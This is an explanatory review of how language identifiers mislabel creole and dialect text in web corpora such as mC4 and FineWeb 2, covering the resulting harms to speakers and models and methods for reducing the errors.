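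Every dataset looks better when its languages are weighted by size, because the largest languages have the cleanest text. Eight of these languages, all European, supply more than 63% of mC4. A developer who reads a random sample of mC4 will therefore see mostly good English, Russian, Spanish and German, and may not notice that half of the Corsican corpus is in another language.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that non-linguistic text is a more common problem than text in the wrong language. Their averages clearly support this only for CCAligned. The two problems are about equally common in OSCAR, and wrong-language text is more common in the other three datasets.

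Text in the wrong language was often in a related language with more resources, but not always a European one. Much of the Shona corpus in mC4 was in Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, for which mC4's language identifier had no label. Much of the Hawaiian corpus was in Twi, a language of Ghana. European text was a large problem in mC4's corpus of Japanese in Latin letters, where only 13% of lines were correct and the rest included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

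Creoles made up very little of the audit. Haitian Creole appeared in two datasets and Chavacano in one.

| Corpus | Lines in the corpus | Correct | Mistranslated | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole, CCAligned | 558,167 | 56% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| Haitian Creole, OSCAR | 10 | 30% | – | 0% | 70% |
| Chavacano, OSCAR | 1 | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |

The CCAligned corpus is less useful than its 56% rate of correct lines suggests, since two-thirds of those lines were boilerplate and only 8% of the sample consisted of natural sentences of reasonable length. The seven bad Haitian Creole lines in the OSCAR corpus were non-linguistic material, not French or English. These three corpora are too few, and two of them are too small, to show whether a lot of European-language text is labeled as creole.

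The audit could measure precision but not recall, because the volunteers checked each language by reading only lines already labeled as that language. If CLD3 had placed a Haitian Creole page in the French part of mC4, the page could not have appeared in their Haitian Creole sample.

### Creole text that goes missing

GlotCC, the corpus that Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze sorted with GlotLID, has 49 pages of Réunion Creole and 100 of Lesser Antillean Creole, although Dent and colleagues note that both languages have vibrant online communities. GlotCC draws on one Common Crawl snapshot and parts of two others. Dent and colleagues searched the December 2024 snapshot for distinctive creole words and found several hundred pages reliably in Lesser Antillean Creole. This suggests that GlotCC missed many pages, but the reason is unclear. GlotLID may have labelled them as French or another creole, or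 a later filter may have removed them.

Creole text is also split between language codes. Lesser Antillean Creole is a chain of closely related varieties spoken on several islands, and it has two standard codes, officially for Saint Lucia and Guadeloupe. Corpora are inconsistent about which code they give text from Martinique and Dominica. The Saint Lucia corpus that Dent and colleagues took from GlotCC had only six documents, one of which was noise.

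The FineWeb 2 developers also published the pages their filters rejected, so researchers can check how much creole text the filters removed. Dent and colleagues tested both the kept and the rejected pages, counting a page as usable if it had at least five different words from a list of distinctive words for the creole.

| Label in FineWeb 2 (thousands of pages) | Kept | Usable among kept | Rejected | Usable among rejected | Usable in total |
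|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Antillean Creole, Saint Lucia code | 1.1 | 0.9 | 109.0 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Lesser Antillean Creole, Guadeloupe code | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| French Guianese Creole | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Haitian Creole | 224.4 | 222.8 | 4,466.7 | 351.0 | 573.8 |
| Seychelles Creole | 3.5 | 3.1 | 233.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Mauritian Creole | 20.4 | 7.8 | 807.0 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
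| Réunion Creole | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |

Searching the rejected pages increased the usable text for the Saint Lucia code from 900 pages to 8,300. It also more than doubled the usable Haitian Creole text and nearly doubled the usable Mauritian Creole text.

These gains do not measure over-prediction of French or English, because GlotLID had already labelled every rejected page in the table as creole. Only the later quality filters rejected them. Creole pages that GlotLID labelled as French are in neither group, and their number is unknown.

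The table also gives evidence of the reverse error, in which other text is labelled as creole. Of the roughly 827,000 pages that GlotLID labelled as Mauritian Creole, fewer than 2% passed the word test. About 2% passed for Seychelles Creole, 12% for Haitian Creole and 69% for Réunion Creole. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the test misses some real creole pages; it recognised 79% of French Guianese Wikipedia articles. Still, most pages labelled as Mauritian, Seychelles or Haitian Creole appear to be something else. Even among the Mauritian pages that FineWeb 2 kept, most of the text was noise, such as repeated phrases from commercial websites. Strict filtering was therefore justified, but it also removed much of the real text.

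A few of the rejected pages that passed the word test were also in the wrong language, including Hiligaynon (a Philippine language) and French spelled phonetically. Dent and colleagues judged that most of the others were in the right creole or a close relative.

Another corpus, MADLAD-400, covers 419 languages and draws on all Common Crawl snapshots up to August 2022. Its creoles include Haitian, Saint Lucian, Mauritian, Seychelles, Réunion and Belizean Creole. Its developers identified languages with a larger neural network than GlotLID. Dent and colleagues tested its pages in five French-based creoles, and at least 98% in each language passed the word test, compared with 38% of the Mauritian pages that FineWeb 2 kept. Dent and colleagues describe these corpora as sizeable but report percentages, not page counts, so the comparison shows that MADLAD-400 is cleaner but not how much creole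 text it missed.

In a small test, Dent and colleagues mixed 200 French Guianese Creole articles from Wikipedia with 9,800 French ones. GlotLID found 182 of the 200, and all 200 when they restricted it to French, French Guianese Creole and English. Removing labels does not change the ranking of those that remain, so GlotLID probably had not labeled the 18 missing articles as French or English. It more likely labeled them as a related creole. However, GlotLID was trained partly on Wikipedia, and it could well label more creole posts as French when their spelling is French-like.

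### Creole and dialect text in English corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured how much non-English text is in corpora that developers describe as English. They ran fastText's language identifier on each line and counted the line as non-English if another language scored above 0.6.

| Training data | Estimated foreign text | Share of the data |
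|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 million tokens | 0.05% |
| RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | 222 million tokens | 0.78% |
| C4, the English web corpus behind the model T5 | 406 million tokens | 0.22% |

The figure for C4 is a projection from the first 50 million documents. C4's developers had used a language identifier to remove other languages, but hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens remained.

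Blevins and Zettlemoyer list every language with at least 10,000 tokens in any of the English corpora they examined. None of the roughly 60 languages is a creole. These corpora may still contain creole text, because fastText has no label for Nigerian Pidgin or Singlish and would mostly count Pidgin lines in C4 as English.

No published count of creole text in English or French corpora appears to exist. Searching for lines that contain several words such as "wetin" and "abeg" (please) would give a rough minimum for the amount of Pidgin, but would miss formal Pidgin, which can look the same as English.

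The opposite error affects dialects of English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines marked as foreign in each of six corpora, and 124 of the 1,200 lines were entirely English. A collection of stories had the most, with 55 of 200, many of them snippets of dialogue. These lines tended to be short, and many were in non-standard English, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin ova dem trees". Deleting everything an identifier marks as foreign will remove some dialect writing from the English corpus but leave in Nigerian Pidgin that the identifier scores as English.

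Language identification errors that ruin a creole corpus can barely affect an English one. Suppose a crawl has 100 million pages, of which 10,000 are in Nigerian Pidgin and the rest are in English, and the identifier labels 1% of the English pages as Pidgin and 10% of the Pidgin pages as English. The Pidgin corpus would contain about 1 million English pages and only 9,000 Pidgin pages, while the English corpus would lose 1% of its pages and gain 1,000 Pidgin pages.

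| Corpus | English pages | Pidgin pages | Share in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98,990,100 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 999,900 | 9,000 | 99.1% |

The identifier's error rate is ten times higher on Pidgin than on English. But because English pages far outnumber Pidgin pages, the English corpus contains almost no errors, while the Pidgin corpus is nearly all misclassified English. If the identifier has no Pidgin label and puts every Pidgin page in the English corpus, there is no Pidgin corpus, but the English corpus is still 99.99% English, so a developer who checks only that corpus has no reason to look for a problem.

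Even a tiny share of an English corpus can be a lot of text for a creole. RoBERTa's training data has about 28.3 billion English tokens. If 0.01% of them were Pidgin, that would be 2.8 million tokens, more than the 2.1 million Czech tokens that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found.

### New identifiers learn from old ones

Developers need text whose language is known to train and test an identifier. For small languages, the quickest source is often text labelled by an older identifier, so the new one can fail on the same kinds of text.

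Suppose the web has 1,000 pages in Mauritian Creole. An old identifier finds 400 of them, mostly in standard spelling, and labels the other 600 as French. Speakers confirm that the 400 pages are in Creole, and these pages become a test set. A new identifier then finds 380 of the 400, for a reported recall of 95%. If it finds only 180 of the other 600, its true recall is 56%, but the test cannot detect this because the test set leaves out the pages most likely to be labeled French.

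Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, who developed CommonLID, describe this problem in their own test set. For each language, they used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to select up to 1,000 documents per identifier from each of two snapshots, then added up to 4,000 documents from MADLAD-400. They call this selection a key limitation, partly because it favoured genres similar to the training data of the existing systems. The three identifiers were also among the eight they tested, which may have skewed the results.

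People collecting creole text from the web had little choice but to use automatic language identification. If 1 page in 10,000 is in Nigerian Pidgin, a volunteer would have to read about 10,000 random pages to find one, and most creoles are much rarer on the web.

OpenLID-v3 has similar ties to older identifiers. One of Fedorova and colleagues' test sets consists of web documents that human checkers confirmed version 2 had labelled correctly, so version 2 has perfect recall on it by construction. For some languages, they corrected this by relabelling the documents that version 2 had got wrong. They also took some of the new training text from GlotLID's data. The developers of HPLT 4.0, the successor to HPLT 3.0, then kept text only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on the label. Because the two identifiers learned partly from the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label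 is correct than agreement between two independent identifiers would be.

A language identifier can also favor the kind of text it was trained on, and the corpora it sorts can pass that bias to later identifiers. GlotLID learned many small languages mainly from Bible translations, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that it tends to select religious text from the web. *FineWeb2*, whose corpus GlotLID sorted, reports that many of its small-language datasets consist almost entirely of Bible or Wikipedia content. In the creole parts of FineWeb 2, Dent and colleagues found that Bible translations were prominent in Lesser Antillean Creole and that most French Guianese text came from Wikipedia. A single language activist had written much of the Mauritian text, and one local newspaper supplied most of the Réunion text. An identifier trained on these corpora would learn the spelling habits of a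 few writers and might fail to recognize text by others.

Test scores can hide this weakness. GlotLID's macro-averaged F1 was 93.0% on Bible text and 68.6% on the web text in CommonLID, counting only the languages GlotLID covers. The two sets include different languages, so genre does not explain the whole gap, but the Bible score is a poor guide to how GlotLID would do on a comment thread.

A model trained on an older identifier's output does not always reproduce its errors. Caswell and colleagues trained a larger model on both clean labelled text and the noisy text from their own crawl. Filtering the crawl with this model raised the median share of correct sentences from about 5% to 71%, but the share for Guinea-Bissau Creole stayed at 0%.

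The shortage of recognised text also limits what speakers can contribute. At the online events where volunteers labelled text for CommonLID, some could do very little because existing identifiers had found so few documents in their languages.

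## Effects on language models and on speakers

An identifier's errors raise a fairness question in two parts: whether its error rate differs between groups of speakers, and who bears the cost of the errors. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, gave the first part an exact form. They subtract an identifier's accuracy on one group's text from its accuracy on another's:

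disparity = P(correct | group A) − P(correct | group B)

A disparity of zero means that the identifier is equally accurate on two groups of writers. The disparity depends on which label counts as correct. That label is English for text in a dialect of English and Nigerian Pidgin for text in Nigerian Pidgin. An identifier without a Nigerian Pidgin label has an accuracy of zero on Pidgin text, so its disparity between English and Pidgin writers equals its accuracy on English.

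Misidentification usually harms people who had no part in choosing the identifier. If an analyst studying public opinion keeps only the tweets labelled as English, the results leave out any author whose tweets the identifier mistakes for Danish, and that author never finds out. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) argues that African-American English cannot be separated from its speakers, who are mainly Black Americans, or from the racism they face. On this view, a high error rate on a dialect is unequal treatment of the people who use it. The same reasoning applies to creoles that outsiders dismiss as broken English.

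### African-American English on Twitter

African-American English has its own grammar and vocabulary. A speaker can say "he woke" for "he is woke", and "finna" means "about to". When Blodgett and O'Connor gave langid.py two tweets with these features, it labelled both as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

Their study expanded a 200-tweet test from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started from 59.2 million public tweets sent in the United States in 2013 and matched each tweet's location to census data on the neighbourhood. A statistical model then learned which words go with which neighbourhoods. They used its output to select 10,000 tweets with mostly African-American-associated words and 10,000 with mostly white-associated words. A manual check of several hundred suggested that nearly all were in English, so they counted any label other than English as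 an error.

The language of short texts is harder to identify, and the two groups' tweets differ in length, so Blodgett and O'Connor compared tweets of similar length. Each cell below shows the percentage labelled as English, first for African-American-aligned tweets and then for white-aligned ones.

| Identifier | Up to 5 words | 6–10 words | 11–15 words | Over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
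| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 / 73.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The identifiers were more accurate on white-aligned tweets than on African-American-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gap was largest for Twitter's own identifier on the shortest tweets, where it correctly identified 73.7% of white-aligned tweets and 54.0% of African-American-aligned ones. An analyst who relied on it would undercount short African-American-aligned tweets by 27% relative to white-aligned ones. Tweets this short made up 41.7% of all African-American-aligned tweets in the corpus.

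Subtracting accuracies can make a disparity look small. On tweets of more than 15 words, langid.py's accuracy gap was only 3.6 points, but its error rate was 19 times as high for one group as for the other (3.8% versus 0.2%). The 3.6-point gap hardly matters to an analyst counting tweets, but the ratio of error rates is more useful to a writer who wants to know how often the software will get their language wrong.

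Blodgett and O'Connor infer the groups from words and neighbourhoods, not from how writers describe themselves, and not all African-Americans speak the dialect. They also do not tabulate the wrong labels, so the two Danish results are examples and do not show that the errors favour European languages.

### English tweets by country

Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, made a similar comparison between countries for public health research, where researchers search tweets for signs of outbreaks and usually begin by keeping those in one language. They collected 984,000 tweets from January 2016 that contained at least one of 385 health-related terms and were sent from major cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. In a sample of 1,000, 99.4% were in English, so the share that an identifier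 labelled as English was a good estimate of its recall.

Jurgens and colleagues fitted a regression that uses a country's Human Development Index, a score combining life expectancy, education and income, to predict whether an identifier will label a tweet from that country as English. For both langid.py and CLD2, recall was lower in countries with a lower index. Health researchers would thus miss the most tweets in countries whose authorities have the fewest other ways to track disease. Jurgens and colleagues did not follow any outbreaks, so the harm to public health is an inference.

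EquiLID, the identifier Jurgens and colleagues built, had higher recall for countries at every level of development. It found 30% more tweets in the least developed countries, and improved recall by 23.9% for Nigeria and 17.4% for India. Much of its training text came from Twitter users around the world. If at least 95% of a user's tweets had the same label, Jurgens and colleagues assigned that language to all of them, which corrected many labels on dialect writing. They checked 500 tweets whose label this rule changed and found that the original label was wrong for 98.6% of them.

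This rule is risky for creoles because it would relabel as English the Pidgin tweets of a Nigerian who tweets mostly in English. The paper's example of Nigerian dialect includes the phrase "nyt gan u dey tweet", in which "dey" is the Pidgin verb marker. Recognising more varieties of English can therefore conflict with recognising English-based creoles. EquiLID also over-predicted English for other languages. Of its 909 errors on a test set of tweets in 70 languages, 328 were messages in Hindi, Urdu, Tagalog, Telugu or Punjabi that it labelled as English because they were written in Latin letters or included English words.

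### English filters for training data

Later studies have examined the filters that developers use to build English training corpora. *AboutMe* (2024) used websites' self-descriptions to link pages to places, and simulated removing the pages with the lowest English scores. With CLD2, pages associated with Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of product names and foreign place names, and others mixed languages. The study found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. This is compatible with the results of Jurgens and colleagues, because a country such as India can have a large economy but a low development index, and web pages differ from tweets.

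In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African-American English, which they call African American Language. In each of 12 mostly English corpora, a classifier assigned between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents to the dialect. They also ran 16 automatic filters, including language filters, on equal numbers of web documents in the dialect and in mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the dialect documents lower scores on average, which makes those documents more likely to be removed.

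That second result is weaker than it looks because Deas and colleagues picked the documents with the same statistical model that Blodgett and O'Connor had used. Three native speakers checked documents from the C4 corpus and found features of the dialect in only 23% of those the model had rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The web documents in the filter test probably included such lists too, and a good filter would score them low.

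The C4 documents also contained creole text. Native speakers noticed a passage in Hawaiian Creole. Another passage, which Deas and colleagues list among hip hop lyrics, begins "You go dey hear: ha ha! Catch am, catch am!" and looks like Nigerian Pidgin. C4's developers kept only pages that their identifier scored as at least 99% English. These two passages show that some creole text passes even a strict English filter, but they are too few to show how much.

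### From a wrong label to a weaker model

Researchers who want better identifiers often describe all or part of a feedback loop. Wrong labels shrink a language's corpus, and a model trained on less text is worse in that language. Companies then have little reason to support the language in their products, and identifier developers have little reason to add a label for it, so its text continues to be mislabeled.

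Web corpora miss a great deal of creole text, but nobody has counted the pages lost because an identifier labeled them French or English. Mislabeled pages may still be used to train language models. Pidgin text in an English corpus, for example, trains any model that uses the corpus, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute part of the multilingual ability of English models to stray foreign text. The loss is clearest for people who need a corpus of the creole itself.

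Translation experiments in *CreoleVal* (2024) offer direct evidence for the second step, from less text to a weaker model. Lent and colleagues trained models to translate between Mauritian Creole and English and compared them with earlier models trained on less text. The table gives the Creole-to-English BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training sentence pairs | Model trained from scratch | Model adapted from a multilingual one |
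|---|---|---|
| 21,810, from varied sources | 11.1 | 24.9 |
| 167,010, religious | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| 188,820, both sets | 20.5 | 25.7 |

A model trained from scratch nearly doubled its score when given almost nine times as much text, while a model that had already learned other languages gained less than a point. The second model also did better with the small varied set than with the much larger religious one, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount. This matters for language identification because identifiers trained on Bible translations tend to find more religious text. Lent and colleagues' Haitian Creole models were also trained on religious text, and their translations of educational material tended to contain religious phrases that were not in the original.

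The remaining steps rest on argument. Dent and colleagues write that companies treat identification mainly as a way to route text to translation, and that better identification of small languages brings no clear revenue. *Language (Technology) is Power* quotes an account of an employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English who asked about African-American English. The boss answered that Apple products were "for the premium market". In that anecdote, the boss based the decision on the expected customers, not on how well a model worked.

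None of these studies measures how identifier errors on a creole affect the quality of a language model. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues say that better identifiers would improve language models for many languages, but they do not test this. The closest experiment, the FineWeb 2 comparison of GlotLID score cut-offs, used the same identifier throughout. To test the effect, researchers could sort the same crawl with two identifiers, train otherwise identical models on the two resulting datasets, and compare them on questions written by speakers of the creole.

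### How well models handle creoles

In 2024, creoles were almost absent from the training data of common multilingual models. Of the four models Lent and colleagues examined, two were trained on data that included Haitian Creole and two on data with no creole. They trained two of the models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English reading-comprehension questions and tested them on 120 questions about children's stories, translated into two creoles.

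| Test language | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Haitian Creole, direct translation | 51.6% | 39.2% |
| Haitian Creole, adapted to Haitian life | 50.8% | 43.3% |
| Mauritian Creole | 49.1% | 43.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%. mBERT was trained on Haitian Creole but not on Mauritian Creole, yet its scores on the two differ by only about three questions. The gap between the creoles and English is larger, but the practice questions were also in English. The test did not include French, the lexifier of both creoles.

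*NaijaFacts* (2026) compares a creole, Nigerian Pidgin, with its lexifier, English. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues had native speakers write 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, and asked eight models each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three of the languages.

| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
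|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS, adapted to Nigerian languages | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1, adapted to African languages | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 20.1 | 17.5 | 11.3 |

The models scored 2.6 points lower on average when asked in Pidgin than in English, and almost 9 points lower in Yoruba. All scores were low because the models did not know most of the statistics in any language. The same questions about Britain and the United States are a better test of the effect of language, because the models answered about half of them correctly in English. On those questions, they scored about 5 points lower in Pidgin and 22 to 24 points lower in Yoruba.

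This result complicates the chain. Models understood Nigerian Pidgin better than Yoruba, even though Yoruba has a label in lid.176 and Pidgin has none, and Pidgin has the smallest Wikipedia of the five languages, with about 1,600 articles. Afolabi and colleagues explain that an English-based creole can largely be understood through English, so the resemblance to the lexifier that misleads identifiers helps language models. However, the test covers only short questions with short answers, so it gives little evidence of whether a model can write Pidgin, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report.

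Writing is harder for models, at least in Haitian Creole, whose spelling differs much more from that of its lexifier. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) asked small and medium-sized models for short stories. The models wrote coherent English, but most, including some that reportedly cover Haitian Creole, could not produce more than a few coherent sentences in it.

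Mistral's models did best, so Clervilsson and Guo used them for the main test, filling a blank in a Haitian Creole sentence with, for example, a dish, an author or a place. They scored the answers against lists compiled largely by native speakers. The medium-sized Mistral model scored lower on Haitian culture than on French culture in the three categories they compared, and it often mixed up French and Haitian Creole forms of place names.

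The comparison with French is rough because it combines knowledge of a language with knowledge of a country, which *NaijaFacts* keeps separate. Scoring by exact match also penalises spellings missing from the lists, a particular problem for Haitian Creole because its spelling varies so much. The French place names resemble a lexifier error, but nothing in the study connects them to mislabelled training text.

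### Louisiana Creole on social media

A wrong label can harm speakers even when it doesn't affect a model's training. Louisiana Creole is critically endangered because its speakers have been shifting to English for more than a century. The movement to revive it is active on Facebook, Discord and other platforms, where learners and speakers write to each other in Creole and English. According to Dent and colleagues, automatic translations that treat their posts as French lead to misunderstandings.

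Dent and colleagues wrote the sentence that Google Translate misidentified as Bambara themselves, to avoid exposing posts from a real group. The sentence, "Mo sòr fé ègzemp-çila pou montré kofè li marsh pa", means "I just made this example to show why it does not work". Google Translate returned "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa", apparently reading "kofè" (why) as "coffee" and leaving the last three words untranslated. The example shows what a reader gets when this happens, but one invented sentence cannot show how often it does.

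Dent and colleagues conclude that users can reduce the effects of misidentification but cannot correct it. Some platforms let them rate a translation, turn off automatic translation, or steer it toward Haitian Creole, which is at least a related language. Google Translate keeps a shortlist of recently used languages, but neither it nor the social media platforms let users choose Louisiana Creole.

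Mistranslation is a visible consequence, but others would be harder to notice. A platform that labels a Pidgin post as English may also apply its English moderation rules to it. *Language (Technology) is Power* cites studies in which toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. Creole posts could be affected in the same way, but neither that article nor Dent and colleagues measure this.

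### Whether communities want their text collected

A language identifier needs text in a creole to learn to recognize it, and the creole's speakers may not want to supply that text. Dent and colleagues acknowledge that identifying small languages accurately can conflict with protecting privacy, since the most helpful clues include which community a post comes from. They do not think anyone must build an identifier for a community that has raised concerns about surveillance.

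Deas and colleagues warn that adding more African-American English to training corpora without its speakers' consent could increase privacy risks and spread caricatures of the dialect. They also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. Speakers may want software to understand their language but not imitate it.

Some researchers have acted on concerns about sensitive data and data ownership. Lent and colleagues left a Haitian translation dataset out of *CreoleVal* because it was created to help victims of the 2010 earthquake and contains sensitive data. In 2021 they had trained models on text messages about the same earthquake. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered authorship to volunteers who labelled at least 100 documents for CommonLID, partly to give contributors ownership of their data. These volunteers had not necessarily written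 the web pages they labelled.

A second objection is that once a platform shows it can recognise a language, users may expect moderation, abuse detection and ranking in it too. Dent and colleagues note that these can take far more work than the identifier. They argue for separating recognition from full support. A platform could recognise Louisiana Creole only to stop translating it as French. For what the linguist Steven Bird calls local languages, they would judge success by local needs and resources, and those needs may not include a chatbot or a translation system.

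These objections are good reasons not to collect text without permission or assume that every language needs every product. They are weaker reasons to leave current systems as they are. Even if a community keeps its posts out of every corpus, the identifier still labels whatever its members write. A platform could stop translating Louisiana Creole posts as if they were French, without collecting any Creole text, by letting users mark a post as being in a language the platform does not support.

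## Methods that reduce the errors, and what each costs

Letting users mark a post as being in an unsupported language could prevent some bad translations, but marking billions of crawled pages by hand is impractical. For web text, developers have to change the identifier, its training text, or how they use its output. Researchers designed most methods for low-resource languages in general, so the evidence that they help creoles is often indirect.

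### More labels and cleaner training text

An identifier with no label for a creole mislabels every text in that creole, so the most direct remedy is to add the label. To build GlotLID, Kargaran and colleagues collected 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages from Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks, volunteer translations and religious texts. They generally avoided text crawled from the web because its language labels are unreliable. For 167 of the languages, GlotLID either found almost nothing or produced too many false positives, often because it had very little training text, so they claim good performance for only 1,665. They kept all 1,832 labels anyway, because a weak label can still catch text that would otherwise be labelled as a related language.

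The clearest sign that extra labels reduce the bias toward English comes from a test on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GlotLID's F1 for English was 0.85, against 0.43 for OpenLID, which has about 200 labels. If both models found all the English lines, which is likely with such formal text, only 27% of the lines OpenLID labelled as English were English, compared with 74% for GlotLID. Many of the lines OpenLID wrongly labelled as English were probably in languages it does not cover.

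Even when an identifier has a label for a creole, it can still mistake the creole for its lexifier. GlotLID has a label for Liberian English, but it labelled 254 Liberian English test sentences, at least a quarter of the total, as standard English. Some apparent errors come from bad data. GlotLID labelled 156 sentences from its test set for Piaroa, an Indigenous language of Venezuela and Colombia, as Spanish. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that their Piaroa text contains a lot of Spanish, in which case the Spanish label was correct for some of these sentences. Creole text collected from bilingual websites could easily have the same flaw.

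Most of the training text for the smallest languages is religious, and Kargaran and colleagues warn that many Bible translations do not reflect how people use the language.

Burchell and colleagues focused on the quality of OpenLID's training text. Two of them read a random sample of up to 500 lines from every source and every language. When they did not know a language, they compared the sample's accents, common words, prefixes and suffixes with those in a reference text. They then trained OpenLID with the same program and settings as an earlier Facebook identifier, so any difference in performance should come from the data.

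On the 193 languages that both identifiers cover, average F1 rose from 0.950 to 0.959 and the false positive rate fell by about an eighth. The 28 languages with the least text barely improved, from 0.897 to 0.900. Burchell and colleagues suspect this is because both teams had to use the same few sources for them. The seven best-resourced languages gained the most, from 0.855 to 0.897, and their false positive rate fell by about three quarters. Better training text therefore seems to reduce the over-prediction of large languages, even when it barely improves the identification of small ones.

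### Withholding a label

An identifier can also return no label when its top confidence score is too low. Kargaran and colleagues tested several cut-offs on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including some in languages the identifiers did not cover. Each cell gives F1, then the false positive rate.

| Identifier | Languages in the average | No cut-off | Cut-off at 0.3 | Cut-off at 0.5 |
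|---|---|---|---|---|
| lid.176 | 124 | 0.566, 0.79% | 0.644, 0.25% | 0.647, 0.14% |
| OpenLID | 159 | 0.645, 0.56% | 0.676, 0.46% | 0.718, 0.34% |
| GlotLID | 374 | 0.750, 0.15% | not reported | 0.734, 0.07% |

lid.176 had the most to gain, since it covers only a minority of the languages in the test. A cut-off of 0.5 removed more than four fifths of its false positives and raised its F1. GlotLID's false positive rate fell by half, but it lost enough correct labels for its F1 to drop slightly.

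A cut-off helps only if the wrong label has a low score. lid.176 gave English a score of 87.46% on the Nigerian Pidgin sentence and 88.19% on the Singlish one, so a cut-off of 50% would leave both labelled as English. The method should work better against unrelated European labels, which are more likely to be chosen by a small margin.

Cut-offs can also discard creole text that the identifier has recognised. Suppose GlotLID scores a page from Dominica at 0.40 for the Saint Lucia code of Lesser Antillean Creole and 0.35 for the Guadeloupe code. A cut-off of 0.5 would discard the page because neither score reaches it, although together they give Lesser Antillean Creole 0.75. Kargaran and colleagues recommend adding up the scores of a language's varieties in such cases.

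Version 3 of OpenLID combines a cut-off of 0.5 with a label for text that is not in any language. Fedorova and colleagues trained this label on material that GlotLID's developers had marked as undetermined or non-linguistic. The label helps keep computer code and broken encodings out of small languages' corpora, but the model also applies it to real language. When Fedorova's team examined errors on parliamentary speeches from the Balkans, they found that long run-on sentences, missing punctuation and very colloquial wording often led to the "not a language" label. Many creole posts have the same features, so the label could remove some of the text that developers most want to find.

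A stricter rule keeps a text only if two identifiers agree on its label. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID on 4,744 samples of Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of northern Italy.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v3 | 96.5% | 74.2% |
| GlotLID | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| Both agree | 98.5% | 69.0% |

Average recall fell only slightly, but the rule removed 45% of the Venetian samples while leaving the amounts of Ligurian and Friulian roughly unchanged. The two identifiers never agreed on tweets by people writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, although OpenLID-v3 alone found 76% of the Bosnian users, 55% of the Croatian ones and 31% of the Serbian ones.

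None of these case studies includes a creole. The rule also has a drawback for creoles, because two identifiers can agree on a language only if both have a label for it. The first version of OpenLID had labels for only five creoles, so most of GlotLID's creole labels could never pass a test of agreement with it.

### Word lists

A word list can catch errors that character n-grams cause. Caswell and colleagues made two kinds of list to clean up the text their identifier had collected.

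One filter uses an ordinary vocabulary list for each language, with a median length of about 15,000 words. It deletes a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on the list. This works well on English essay advertisements that the identifier has mislabelled as Oromo, because "essay" contains common Oromo n-grams but is not an Oromo word. The filter cannot separate Nigerian Pidgin from English, because the two share so many words that most English sentences would pass.

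The other list contains only words distinctive of the language, and the filter keeps a sentence if it contains at least one of them. To find these words, Caswell and colleagues gave each word a score that rises with its frequency in the language and falls with its frequency on the web and the number of other languages that use it. They measured web frequency in a random sample of seven million sentences. If "wetin" occurs 3,000 times per million words in Pidgin and 0.5 times per million on the web, for example, the ratio is 6,000. A word such as "for", which is about equally common in both, has a ratio close to 1 and would not make the list.

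They compared both filters with a larger neural model. Human raters estimated the share of sentences in the right language after each method.

| Label | No filter | At least 20% known words | At least one distinctive word | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Chuvash (Russia) | 5% | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
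| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Median of all languages tested | 5.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 71.2% |

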